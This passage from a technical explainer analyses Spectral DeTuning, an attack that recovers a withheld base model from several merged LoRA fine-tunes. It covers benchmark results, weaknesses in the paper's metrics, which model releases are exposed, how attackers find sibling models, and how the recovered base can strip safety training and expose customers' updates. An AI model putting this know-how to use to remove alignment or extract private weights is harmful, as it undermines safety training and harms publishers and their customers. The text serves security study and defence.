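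The 3 × 3 example behaves the same way. The loss is 2 after the first round and 2/9 after the second, and it is always six times the total squared error in the base. The attacker sees the loss fall by a factor of nine each round and can infer that the squared error is falling just as fast.

A low loss is good evidence of recovery only under the conditions that make the base model unique. The correlation also comes from one model family, in runs where recovery was succeeding.

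### Where it can stall

Horwitz and colleagues give no proof that Spectral DeTuning recovers the original base model. Each round either lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, so the loss eventually levels off, possibly above zero.

Shi and colleagues prove a stronger result for a related algorithm, which also alternates between estimating what several datasets share and what is unique to each. They show that it converges to the correct answer, but their proof assumes that the shared part is low-rank, so it does not cover LoRA siblings.

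*Alternating minimization and alternating descent over nonconvex sets* (2017) studies another problem of this kind, separating a low-rank matrix from one in which most entries are zero. One of its guarantees requires the noise to be small compared with the r-th singular value of the true low-rank matrix, which is the strength of that matrix's weakest component. The result doesn't apply directly to Spectral DeTuning, but weak components could plausibly cause trouble there too. In the 6 × 6 example, the algorithm failed because a leftover from one model was stronger than a genuine component of another.

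Stalling does occur in practice. In one Stable Diffusion run, a few layers failed to converge while almost all the others did, and the poor results for ViT with rank-32 updates and five siblings also suggest stalling. An attacker could probably identify the stalled layers, because the algorithm computes a separate loss for each matrix and the loss for a stalled layer should level off far above the others. Since the layers are independent, the attacker could then rerun only those layers, with more siblings or a slower increase in rank, and keep the matrices that had already converged.

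## How exactly have image and language models been recovered?

Horwitz and colleagues recovered the image classifier ViT, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the language model Mistral-7B. They used five to twelve siblings at a time, and in the main tests a typical recovered weight differed from the true one by about 0.00000001 or less. The two recovered image models behaved almost exactly like the originals. The recovered Mistral produced nearly the same text as the original in one test and matched it less consistently in another. All three base models were already public, and the researchers merged the siblings themselves, so these were laboratory tests of the attack.

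### The four sets of siblings

*LoWRA Bench* (LoRA Weight Recovery Attack Bench) contains four sets of fifteen sibling models, each set fine-tuned from a shared base. One set is built on ViT, one on Stable Diffusion and two on Mistral. To test a new recovery method, researchers can merge the stored LoRA factors into the base, run the method on the merged models and compare the recovered weights with the originals.

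The ViT siblings are the most varied. The base model sorts photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on fifteen small datasets, for tasks such as identifying flowers and pet breeds, reading house numbers, finding tumour tissue in microscope images and counting objects in computer-drawn scenes. Each update has rank 16 and changes two matrices in each of the model's twelve layers. These 24 matrices contain about 14 million of ViT's 86 million weights.

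One contributor, RalFinger, made the fifteen Stable Diffusion LoRAs from CivitAI, all of rank 32, according to the documentation for *LoWRA Bench*.

Horwitz and colleagues trained the Mistral siblings themselves, first by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on conversations from the UltraChat dataset, then by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. The siblings from each stage form a separate set. Their updates have rank 64 and change the four attention matrices in each of Mistral's 32 layers. Those matrices contain about 1.3 billion of the model's seven billion weights.

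Together the four sets have 544 base matrices and 8,160 fine-tuned versions of them. The 544 includes Mistral's 128 matrices twice, once for each stage.

### Measuring the error in the weights

The W-Error is the average, over all the matrices, of the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error. Raising ten to half the W-Error gives the typical error in a weight. A W-Error of −16 means that a typical weight is wrong by about 10⁻⁸, and a W-Error of −5 means that it is wrong by about 0.003.

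The logarithm prevents a few bad matrices from dominating the result. Horwitz and colleagues chose it because a few layers had failed to converge in one Stable Diffusion run, and an ordinary average of the squared errors made the whole recovery look poor. But the W-Error can make a partial failure hard to notice. Suppose 263 of Stable Diffusion's 264 matrices have a mean squared error of 10⁻¹⁶ and the last has 10⁻⁶. The W-Error is −15.96, almost the same as if every matrix had been recovered, while the logarithm of the ordinary average is −8.4.

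A low W-Error shows that the attack has recovered most of the model, but Horwitz and colleagues count an attack as successful only if every matrix is close to the original.

### Measuring behaviour

A small error in the weights could still affect what a model does, so the researchers also compared how each recovered model and the original behaved, using a different measure for each kind of model.

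For ViT, the activation distance is the cosine distance between the vectors that the last main block of each model outputs for the same photograph. It is zero when the vectors point in the same direction. The comparison used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each category.

For Stable Diffusion, Horwitz and colleagues used both models to generate images for 100 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They compared each pair of images with LPIPS, which uses a separate neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person. Identical images score zero. They gave both models the same random seed because image generators start from random noise, and even two copies of one model would produce different images from different noise.

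For Mistral, Horwitz and colleagues collected replies of up to 50 tokens, or word fragments, to 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general requests for testing assistants. Another model, Sentence-BERT, turned each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The SBERT score is the logarithm of the cosine distance between the lists for the two replies being compared, so a lower score means more similar text. They don't give the base of the logarithm, so the scores are hard to convert to ordinary distances.

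They compared the algorithm with using one sibling unchanged and with averaging the weights of all the siblings, both of which an attacker could do without it. For each result they drew a random group of siblings from the fifteen, ran the recovery, and repeated this ten times with new groups. The groups overlapped, and any two groups of twelve drawn from fifteen share at least nine siblings, so the ten Mistral SFT runs are far from independent. The spread between them probably understates how much the results would vary with newly trained siblings.

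### The main results

The W-Errors below are means over the ten runs. The last column converts the result for Spectral DeTuning into a typical difference per weight.

| Model | Siblings used | One sibling | Average of siblings | Spectral DeTuning | Typical error per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 ± 1.9 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 ± 2.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
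| Mistral-7B, SFT | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 ± 1.9 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 ± 1.2 | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

Averaging the siblings gives a typical error two or three times smaller than using one of them. Spectral DeTuning reduces that error by a further factor of about 230,000 for ViT, 140,000 for Stable Diffusion, 4,000 for Mistral SFT and 450,000 for Mistral DPO. Horwitz and colleagues describe the Stable Diffusion result as "almost three times better than the baselines". They seem to have divided one W-Error by another, which greatly understates the improvement because the W-Error is a logarithm.

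Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.01 are about 10⁻⁹ apart, so an error of 10⁻⁹ is about the smallest the format can express in a weight of that size. The DPO error is a hundred times smaller, which for weights of that size would mean that nearly every recovered entry was exactly right.

The behaviour scores mostly agree with the weights:

| Model and measure | One sibling | Average of siblings | Spectral DeTuning |
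|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, activation distance | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.000001 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, LPIPS | 0.514 | 0.482 | 0.009 |
| Mistral-7B SFT, SBERT | −1.0 | −1.0 | −9.3 |
| Mistral-7B DPO, SBERT | −3.1 | −3.5 | −14.7 |

A rough estimate of Stable Diffusion's base weights isn't enough to reproduce the original model's pictures. Averaging five siblings halved the typical weight error, but the pictures were still almost as far from the original model's as those from a single sibling. With the recovered weights, the LPIPS distance fell to 0.009, and the published side-by-side images look almost the same as the originals. Over 200 rounds of one recovery, the pictures generally became more faithful as the weights improved (W-Error and LPIPS had a correlation of 0.88).

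W-Errors from different models are harder to compare. Mistral DPO has by far the lowest, yet Horwitz and colleagues found that its text matched the original's only when they used eight siblings. Its W-Error is low partly because the DPO siblings were already much closer to the base than any of the other models' siblings were. An attacker who had recovered an unknown model to a W-Error of −16 could not tell from that number alone whether it would behave like the original.

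### The uneven result for Mistral SFT

The SBERT score for the SFT siblings averages −9.3, with a standard deviation of 6.9. A spread that wide makes the average misleading. Scores split evenly between about −16 and −2, for example, would have a mean of −9 and a standard deviation of 7. A score of −16 means practically identical text whatever the base of the logarithm, while −2 is not far from the score of an ordinary sibling. So the recovered model may have reproduced the original's replies almost perfectly about half the time and differed noticeably the rest of the time.

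Horwitz and colleagues state that they calculated their standard deviations over the ten runs. If so, about half the runs may have gone well and half badly. If they calculated this particular one over the prompts instead, every run may have matched on some prompts and failed on others.

Small differences in a language model's weights can lead to large differences in its output. The model samples each token from its probabilities, and two nearly identical models with the same seed will usually choose the same token. Once they choose differently, each continues its reply from different text. But this should rarely happen if every weight is wrong by only a few billionths, because the probabilities would be so close. The uneven score suggests that some matrices had much larger errors, which the W-Error would not reveal. Errors for each layer would show whether this is true, but the published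 results for Mistral are averages.

The DPO score of −14.7 is more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3.1. Horwitz and colleagues show ten pairs of replies to randomly chosen prompts from that test, with the differing words marked in red.

### Did the shared training data make Mistral easier?

The Mistral siblings had overlapping training data and the same rank and training settings, so they were more alike than siblings from different publishers would be. If this made their updates similar, recovery should have been harder, because the attack relies on differences between the updates.

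The two baselines give a rough check on whether the siblings' updates are related. If n updates are the same size and unrelated, averaging the siblings divides the mean squared error by n. The more the updates have in common, the less averaging helps. For the twelve SFT siblings, averaging divided the error by only 4.2, so their updates partly pointed the same way. For the eight DPO siblings, it divided the error by 7.1, which is close to what unrelated updates would give. For ViT and Stable Diffusion, with five siblings each, it divided the error by 4.1 and 4.2, also fairly close. These figures are approximate, because real updates differ in size and the W-Error averages logarithms.

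The SFT set thus had the most similar updates. Horwitz and colleagues also used the most siblings for this set and got the least consistent text from it. The similarity may well be the reason, though they did not test this. It did not prevent recovery altogether, so a publisher who trains several versions on much the same data should expect an attacker to need more siblings, but can't count on being safe.

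### Higher and mixed ranks

Horwitz and colleagues also changed parts of the method and the siblings to see when recovery would fail. With the rank scheduler, which begins with rank-1 updates and gradually raises the limit, more than 95% of the 264 Stable Diffusion matrices reached a W-Error of −16 or better, compared with fewer than 40% without it. The scheduler also made recovery faster and the results more uniform across layers.

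In the main experiments, all the siblings in a set had updates of the same rank, which helps the attacker but is unlikely when different people train them. Horwitz and colleagues therefore took six more LoRAs for Stable Diffusion from CivitAI, with ranks of 8, 32, 32, 32, 64 and 100. An attacker would not have needed to know these ranks in advance, because the method for estimating them was right in every test.

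Recovery from the six LoRAs gave a W-Error of −14.5 and an LPIPS of 0.073, while averaging them gave −7.0 and 0.307. Horwitz and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minor. It is small on the logarithmic W-Error scale, but the typical weight error is nearly fifty times larger than in the main Stable Diffusion test, and the LPIPS distance is eight times larger. The recovered model's images are still much closer to the original model's than the averaged model's are. Horwitz and colleagues report no spread for this test, so it is unclear how much the result depends on which six LoRAs were used.

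High ranks caused more trouble for ViT. An appendix has two tables of W-Errors for updates of different ranks:

| Rank of the updates | One table | The other table |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −15.6 | −15.8 |
| 12 | −15.6 | −15.8 |
| 16 | −13.5 | −15.3 |
| 32 | −4.8 | −9.6 |

At rank 32, the worse of the two results has a typical error of 0.004 per weight, which is no better than the error from averaging the siblings in the main ViT test, where the updates had rank 16. The better result is still more than a thousand times less accurate than the recovery at rank 8.

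Both tables are captioned "Using 5 LoRAs", but their contents differ, so one of the captions is probably wrong. The results in the right-hand column are better at every rank, as they would be if those runs had more siblings, but the paper gives no number other than five. Neither table quite agrees with the main result of −15.9 for five siblings at rank 16, although −15.3 is well within the spread of that test. The tables show that recovery of ViT deteriorates badly somewhere between rank 16 and rank 32, but we can't tell from them how much extra siblings help.

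Five siblings were enough to recover Stable Diffusion even though they had rank 32, so that rank is not a general limit. This may be because a rank-32 update can have a few strong components and many negligible ones, which would make recovery easier than the rank suggests. Horwitz and colleagues do not report the strengths of the components for either model, so this is a guess. Either way, a publisher or an attacker can't predict success from the rank and the number of siblings alone.

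### A puzzle about the DPO siblings

A single SFT sibling differs from the original Mistral by about 0.000046 per weight, and a single DPO sibling by only 0.000011. The DPO siblings' text is also closer to the base's. This is unexpected, because Horwitz and colleagues state in an appendix that each DPO model continued the training of one of the SFT models. We would expect it to be at least as far from the base as that SFT model was, unless the second stage undid part of the first. The first version of the paper, from February 2024, has the same figures, so the later revision did not introduce the discrepancy.

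One possible explanation is that the dataset contains only the update from the second stage. The example code for *LoWRA Bench* creates a sibling by adding one stored update to the stored base matrix. If the update for a DPO model leaves out the SFT stage, the code produces Mistral with only DPO training, rather than the model trained in both stages. The documentation doesn't specify whether the update includes the SFT stage.

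If this is what happened, the DPO result is still a valid test of recovering a matrix from eight sums with rank-64 updates, but it would be weaker evidence about models trained with both SFT and DPO. Because each DPO model followed a different SFT model, the released models would share only the original Mistral, and an attacker would have to remove both updates at once. Two rank-64 updates can have a combined rank of 128, which is higher than the rank used in any published Mistral test.

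### The layer count for Stable Diffusion

The paper puts the number of Stable Diffusion matrices to recover at 264 in its summary of the dataset and at 192 in its appendix. Stable Diffusion includes a text encoder, which reads the prompt, and a U-Net, which produces the picture. According to the documentation for *LoWRA Bench*, the LoRAs changed both, but the appendix names only layers in the U-Net. The U-Net has 16 attention blocks with twelve of these matrices each, or 192 in total. The text encoder has twelve layers with six matrices each, which adds 72 and brings the total to 264.

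Only the larger number is consistent with the 544 matrices in the whole dataset, and it also appears in the instructions for running the code. The appendix therefore seems to have left out the text encoder, but the discrepancy does not affect the results. In a smaller slip, the random seeds for the 15 Mistral siblings run from 0 to 14 in the text but from 0 to 15 in the tables, which is one seed too many.

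### How close the tests come to a real attack

Horwitz and colleagues describe the Stable Diffusion test as "in the wild" because someone else had made and published the LoRAs. This makes the test more realistic, since RalFinger trained them to produce attractive pictures and had no reason to make them easy or hard to attack. But all fifteen came from one person and had the same rank and choice of layers. The mixed-rank test partly addresses this limitation, though it used only a single group of six.

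The LoRAs were also separate from the base when Horwitz and colleagues obtained them, and anyone could download the base. This gave the algorithm no unfair advantage, since it received only the merged weights. But the experiment leaves out everything an attacker would have to do before running the algorithm, such as finding enough merged models from one withheld base and working with whatever files their publishers had released.

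The researchers needed public base models to measure accuracy, but a developer could run a test with a private one by publishing several merged models and checking what outsiders recovered against it.

The claims about safety have less direct support. Horwitz and colleagues conclude that the attack can reverse alignment training, but the Mistral test measures only text similarity on ordinary requests. They did not count how often the aligned siblings refused dangerous requests or how often the recovered model answered them. This gap is small when every layer is recovered accurately, because a model with the same weights as the base will answer such requests as the base does. It matters more for the SFT result, where the text did not always match. The test also does not show how much safer the fine-tuning had made Mistral, and therefore how much protection the attack removed.

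### Replications and larger models

No independent replication of these results, and no test of Spectral DeTuning on a model larger than Mistral-7B, seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The evidence that the attack works on real models therefore comes from one research group and one dataset. The code and data are public, so the original experiments are fairly easy to repeat. Trying the method on other models takes more work, because the project notes, as Ecosyste.ms copied them in 2025, list the scripts for preparing a new set of models as "coming soon". When Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a directory of open-source software, last checked the code in July 2026, nobody had updated it since April 2025.

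Model size alone probably isn't a serious obstacle, because the algorithm treats each matrix separately and extra layers mainly add computing time. But larger models also tend to have larger matrices, and their siblings may have updates of higher rank. The ViT results are a reason to test larger models before assuming that recovery will work equally well on them.

Researchers have recovered weights from a larger model in a different setting. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) describes an attack on TaylorMLP, a scheme in which the publisher transforms some of a model's layers before release to keep their original weights secret. The attack recovered those layers of Llama-2-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, in under ten minutes on a machine with 20 processor cores and no GPU. The most expensive recovery cost $0.22. The attack reversed the transformation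 and used no siblings or low-rank updates, so it doesn't confirm the results for LoRA.

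## Which published models are at risk?

Spectral DeTuning threatens a release only if five conditions hold together:

1. The publisher withholds the base.
2. The attacker can obtain full merged weights. Adapters alone, or answers from a server, are not enough.
3. The attacker has enough siblings. In theory three will do, and the published tests used between five and twelve.
4. The siblings descend from one common ancestor.
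5. Every change since that ancestor has low rank, and the changes point in largely different directions.

A common ancestor doesn't help the attacker if ordinary training separates the models from it, because such training isn't limited to changing the weights in a few directions. That is why the Stable Diffusion 1.4 model stood out from those built on 1.5, although the two versions belong to one family. Horwitz and colleagues expect that fully fine-tuned models are probably the hardest case, and their method does not address them.

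A release can also become vulnerable later. A publisher who releases one merged model a year from the same base may be safe for two years, until the third model makes it possible to recover that base. By then the publisher can't recall the first two models, because people have downloaded them.

### Where siblings of a secret base come from

Community image models have many siblings fine-tuned from the same base because that base is public, so there is nothing to recover. This is true of the fifteen Stable Diffusion LoRAs in the published tests and of the adapters that hobbyists make for gpt-oss. Horwitz and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that an attacker can find siblings, since Hugging Face and CivitAI hold many LoRA models with the same source. But strangers can only fine-tune a base they already have, so siblings of a withheld base normally have to come from its owner, or from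 customers whom the owner lets train it.

A vendor that gives each customer a merged model could meet all five conditions. Mistral AI, which made Mistral-7B, advertises more than 100 custom models in production. It lists LoRA among its training methods and offers to run the resulting models on a customer's own machines. In March 2026 it launched Forge, a system for building such models. Mistral AI's *Introducing Forge* names ASML, Ericsson and the European Space Agency among the organisations the company has worked with.

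Some customers guard these models closely. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* describes work for hedge funds on in-house programming languages that never leave the funds' premises.

None of this shows that Mistral's customers could recover a secret base. The company does not say whether it merges the LoRA updates before delivery. Forge also supports further pre-training, which would not leave a low-rank change. BusinessGhana's *Mistral bets on build your own AI* reports that customers can start from Mistral's open-weight models, which anyone can download.

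If a vendor delivered merged LoRA versions of a withheld base, customers would need several of them to recover it. Rival companies are unlikely to pool models trained on their own confidential data, but a single large customer could obtain enough versions by ordering separate models for its legal, sales and engineering departments. Regular updates could also supply enough versions if the vendor retrained each one from the original base. If the vendor instead trained each version from the previous one, every version would contain the first version's LoRA update, and the customer could recover nothing older than the first version.

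Apple's on-device language model is an example of a safer arrangement, at least against this attack. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit that app developers used to train LoRA adapters of about 160 MB each. The adapters stayed separate from the model so that many apps could share one copy of it. The toolkit also included the base model's files, so members of Apple's developer programme who accepted the terms did not need to compute the base. Apple confirmed in a forum thread, *Adapter Training Toolkit*, that it no longer supports adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems.

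With hosted fine-tuning, the provider trains the model and usually keeps it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who can upload training data to such a service and observe the outputs but cannot read the weights. Spectral DeTuning needs those weights, so it cannot be used here, even when customers can download adapters, as they can from Thinking Machines' Tinker.

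A hosted service that offered merged downloads of a secret base would be much more exposed than any of these, because an attacker would not need to find sibling models. A single customer could order three or more fine-tuning jobs and choose unrelated training data for each, so that the updates had little in common.

### The attack returns the common ancestor

Recovering "the base" does not always mean recovering a model without safety training. The attack removes whatever differs between the siblings and keeps whatever they share. Suppose a laboratory has a raw pre-trained model P, trains it once to refuse dangerous requests, and then makes three specialised assistants from the result, S:

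```
P  raw pre-trained model (withheld)
└── S  after safety training (withheld)
    ├── law assistant (published)
    ├── medical assistant (published)
    └── coding assistant (published)
```

In a 6 × 6 example, safety training adds 5 to the fourth diagonal entry of P, which gives S. Three specialisations of S then add 3 to the first, second and third diagonal entries respectively. All three published models contain the 5, so the attacker recovers S rather than P. The recovered model has lost the specialisation but still refuses what S refused.

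Now suppose the laboratory makes the assistants directly from P and gives each its own safety LoRA:

```
P  raw pre-trained model (withheld)
├── law assistant: law LoRA + safety LoRA (published)
├── medical assistant: medical LoRA + safety LoRA (published)
└── coding assistant: coding LoRA + safety LoRA (published)
```

Suppose the safety LoRAs add 5 to the fourth entry of the law assistant, the fifth of the medical assistant and the sixth of the coding assistant. Each assistant now has a combined update of rank 2, and the three updates do not overlap. The attacker recovers P exactly, with the safety training removed.

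A laboratory that trains its model for safety before specialising it therefore loses less. The attacker can still recover S, whose secrecy may be valuable, but does not get the raw model.

This protection can fail if the laboratory also publishes models from higher up the tree. If it made S with LoRA, S is P plus a low-rank update, so an attacker who recovers S can use it alongside other models trained directly from P. With two merged research models that skipped the safety training, the attacker would have three such models and could repeat the calculation to recover P. This second step would fail if the laboratory had used full fine-tuning to make S from P.

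### Do laboratories use LoRA for safety training?

In 2024 Horwitz and colleagues knew of no foundation model that came in several versions and used LoRA for alignment. They saw the two practices developing separately. Meta had released Llama 2 along with several versions of Code Llama, while other developers were using LoRA to build strong models. Their warning was about combining the two. (Meta's family would not have been a useful target anyway, since the company published the weights of the Llama 2 base.)

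Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) have since argued for using LoRA in safety training, in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. Training a model to work through mathematics, science and programming problems step by step often weakens its safety behaviour, and retraining all the weights to restore that behaviour can make the model worse at reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman recommend training a LoRA update on harmful requests paired with refusals, after the reasoning training is complete.

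The tests used three public reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. LoRA made them about as safe as full retraining did and kept their reasoning close to its original level, with a slight drop in some tests. A rank-1 update was enough for the best or nearly the best balance between safety and reasoning, and changing only 16 of the middle layers was often enough too. However, the method was no longer effective on a model trained to follow instructions rather than to reason, so the recommendation is narrow.

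By contrast, full safety training of the 14-billion-weight model produced a change with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so strong directions count more than weak ones. The ordinary rank is at least as high, and after full fine-tuning it is typically as high as the matrix allows.

Separate rank-1 safety LoRAs may resemble one another too closely for an attacker to recover the base model, even though lower ranks usually make recovery easier. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite evidence that a few directions in a model largely control whether it refuses. If a laboratory trained each assistant on the same refusals, all the safety updates might change nearly the same direction.

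In the 6 × 6 example, suppose the three safety LoRAs add 5, 4 and 6 to the same fourth entry. The attacker can then put any number in that entry of the base and each assistant's update will still have rank at most 2, so the siblings no longer determine whether the base had the safety training. If the safety updates were the only changes, Spectral DeTuning would stop at its starting average with zero fitting error, leaving the fourth entry too high by 5, the average of the three safety updates. Recovery is therefore not guaranteed to remove safety training, even when each assistant has a separate safety LoRA. This is a deduction from the algebra, and real safety LoRAs may overlap less.

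Xue and Mirzasoleiman show that LoRA safety training is practical, but not that any laboratory has released a family of models made this way. The 2024 statement may also be out of date. Outsiders can check a family without the laboratory's help by measuring the rank of the differences between its members' weights. If the rank is low, LoRA or something like it probably produced those differences.

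### Finding siblings from their weights

An attacker may not know which published models are related. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, examined more than 800,000 model descriptions on Hugging Face and found that about 60% of the models had no description or no useful information about their origin. Their method, MoTHer, infers the relationships from the weights instead. It first sorts models into families, then identifies which models in each family are directly linked and which model in each pair is the parent.

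For fully fine-tuned models, MoTHer measures the ordinary distance between corresponding matrices and averages it over the layers. In one family of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of steps between models in the tree. For LoRA models, MoTHer subtracts corresponding matrices and takes the highest rank of the differences across layers. If every update has rank 16, a parent and child differ by at most rank 16, while two siblings can differ by rank 32. The closest pairs are therefore likely to be parent and child.

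Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't reveal which model came first. For this MoTHer uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. For the weights w of one layer, with mean μ, it is

mean of (w − μ)⁴ ÷ [mean of (w − μ)²]²

MoTHer adds up the kurtosis values for the layers it compares. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen found that this total generally rises during broad pre-training and falls during specialised fine-tuning, so when one model was fine-tuned from the other, the one with the higher total is probably the parent. They also tried variance, skewness and entropy, but only kurtosis moved consistently in one direction. The rule reverses for broad training, so the user has to specify which kind of training produced each model.

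In the last step, MoTHer combines the two measures by adding a penalty to the distance when a proposed link breaks the kurtosis rule. It then searches for the tree with the smallest total. A link can still break the rule if the distances outweigh the penalty.

The main tests used four sets of 105 image classifiers. Each set contained five families with unrelated bases, all of the same architecture. A link counted as correct only if MoTHer got both the connection and its direction right.

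| How the models were fine-tuned | Correct links |
|---|---|
| LoRA, varying ranks | 100% |
| LoRA, all rank 16 | 96% |
| All weights | 94% |
| A random mixture of LoRA and all weights | 83% |

The last figure is uncertain because the paper's table gives 90% for each of the five families but 83% for the whole set, while the text gives 90% overall. In a larger family of 121 models over five generations, accuracy was 79%. MoTHer also reconstructed the family of Stable Diffusion versions 1.1 to 1.5 with one mistake, identifying version 1.4 as a child of 1.3 when the two are siblings.

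These results are good, but most of them are on models that the researchers trained for the purpose. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) makes this point about MoTHer and offers its own collection as a harder test.

A more important difference for an attacker is that the tests included every model in each family, whereas a collection of siblings from a withheld base lacks the parent. MoTHer picks parents only from the models it has, so it would wrongly make one sibling the ancestor of the others. However, the attacker only needs to sort the models into families, not build a correct tree. MoTHer sorted them without error in the main tests, although the researchers gave it the number of families.

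The search can require fairly little computation. Comparing and grouping 10,000 simulated models took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, excluding download time. The tool in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) also reduces the download, reading 100 to 300 MB of sampled weights from a model of about 15 GB. In a test with 15 models and eight possible bases, it identified the correct parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find and made no false matches.

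modelDNA compares each model with a list of known bases, so a secret base would not appear among its answers. But it samples the same positions in every model of the same shape, and an attacker could use those samples to compare the published models with one another. For a promising pair, downloading one matrix from each would then be enough for a first check of whether their difference has low rank. At 16 bits per weight, a 4096 × 4096 matrix is only about 34 MB.

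Recognising that two models are related is easier than recovering the base model from a fine-tuned one. In one test, modelDNA measured a similarity of 0.998 between Mistral-7B and a copy compressed to about four bits per weight, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. The rounding from compression barely affects recognition, but it is far larger than the errors in the published recoveries.

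Researchers can also infer family trees without reading any weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) does this using the probabilities that models assign to chosen text. A fine-tuned model assigns higher probabilities to its training examples, and models fine-tuned from it tend to inherit the increase. When the researchers had the actual training examples, their method found the correct parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% by chance in a seven-model tree. The user must know the possible training tasks, and the method assumes that no model is missing from the tree. An attacker could use it to show that two hosted models are related, but would still need their weights to recover the base.

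### Has anyone recovered a secret base?

In the known disputes over model origins, people compared models whose weights they already had, and nobody computed a missing base. Bin Adil and Aamir describe how an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B in July 2025. A statistical pattern in the two models' attention layers had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. In June 2024, investigators showed that the Llama3-V project had largely copied MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

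Researchers now use Spectral DeTuning to test proposed defences. *LoREnc* (2026) proposes a scheme for protecting base models and adapters, and uses Spectral DeTuning to measure how well the scheme works. This is evidence that researchers take the attack seriously, but it is not a real-world attack.

It is not known whether anyone has used the attack on a base model that its publisher was actually withholding. The publisher would be unlikely to notice, because the attacker only has to download published files and can do the rest on a private computer. A lack of reported incidents would therefore be weak evidence that none had occurred.

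## What else is exposed once the base is known?

An attacker who has the base can subtract it from any merged model made from it:

Mᵢ = W′ᵢ − W

Subtracting the base from a customised model gives the update that customised it, which the publisher or its customer may also have wanted to keep private. Researchers have used LoRA updates to estimate how many pictures were used in training, some of what those pictures showed, and how well the customised model performs. Some publishers use updates to mark each customer's copy, and those marks may be vulnerable too.

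### Extracting the updates

Spectral DeTuning estimates each sibling's update while it searches for the base, so the attacker already has the updates of the models used in the attack. If an attacker recovers a vendor's base from five merged models, they can subtract it from a sixth to get that model's update, and do the same with any model the vendor later makes from that base. When the base is public, anyone can do this without having to recover it first. Withholding the base therefore protects the customers' fine-tuning as well as the publisher's own work.

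Any error in the recovered base carries over into every update calculated from it. In the main tests by Horwitz and colleagues, the typical error was at most about 1/8,000 of the typical change that fine-tuning made to a weight, but an update could still be badly wrong in a layer where recovery had stalled.

Those tests used 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, more than the typical change of 0.000046 in a Mistral SFT sibling. Rounding would hide many individual changes, but the update's strongest directions are spread over thousands of weights and could still be detectable.

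The updates also leave out anything the vendor trained into the common ancestor, such as a house style that all its customers' versions share.

Subtracting the base weights gives the product BA but not the original factors. For any invertible r × r matrix G, the factors BG and G⁻¹A have the same product as B and A, so nobody can tell from the product which pair the developer trained. This hardly matters to an attacker, because every such pair changes the model in the same way. The attacker can split the product into any convenient pair and save it as a small adapter.

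### How many images someone trained on

In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, the updates were a by-product. The same three researchers and a colleague later studied them directly in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana et al., 2024), and found that image models trained on fewer pictures tend to have larger updates. They attribute this to overfitting, which happens faster when a model sees the same few pictures repeatedly.

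Their method, DSiRe, estimates the number of training images in four steps:

1. Train a set of reference LoRAs on the base model, using known numbers of images.
2. Record the singular values of each reference update, separately for each layer.
3. For each layer of the model under investigation, find the reference LoRA with the most similar singular values, and count one vote for its number of images.
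4. Choose the number with the most votes.

To test it, Salama and colleagues trained 2,350 LoRAs on two versions of Stable Diffusion. The main tests used version 1.5, with pictures of 15 subjects to train the reference LoRAs and pictures of 35 other subjects to train the models under investigation.

| Possible numbers of images | Average error, in images | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.36 | 69% |
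| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 1.48 | 86% |
| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 41.77 | 92% |

The paper's headline error of 0.36 applies only to models trained on one to six images. It is still much better than always guessing "three", which would be wrong by 1.5 images on average. The share of exact answers rises down the table partly because the possible answers are further apart. DSiRe can only output image counts found among its reference models, so in the second test it could not have output the right answer for a model trained on 25 images.

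Most of the information is in the overall size of the update. A simpler version that used only the sum of squared entries in each layer had an average error of 0.43 images in the smallest range. The singular values helped more in the largest range, where they reduced the error from 69 images to 42.

DSiRe needs the base model as well as the update, because the reference LoRAs have to start from the same weights. If the base is withheld, weight recovery would supply both. Training the references need not take much work, since references made from a single subject's pictures gave the right answer about 80% of the time in the middle range. But the attacker would have to guess the training settings, because a longer run or a higher learning rate can also enlarge an update.

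Salama and colleagues suggest that a stock-photo company could use the method to bill customers by the number of pictures they trained on. Knowing the number would also help someone trying to identify or reconstruct the training images, who otherwise cannot tell when they have found them all.

They trained their own LoRAs, so they did not need to extract any from merged models. Nobody appears to have tested a recovered base, but it would probably work almost as well if most of its layers were accurate, because each layer contributes one vote and the accurate layers could outvote a few bad ones.

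### What the update does

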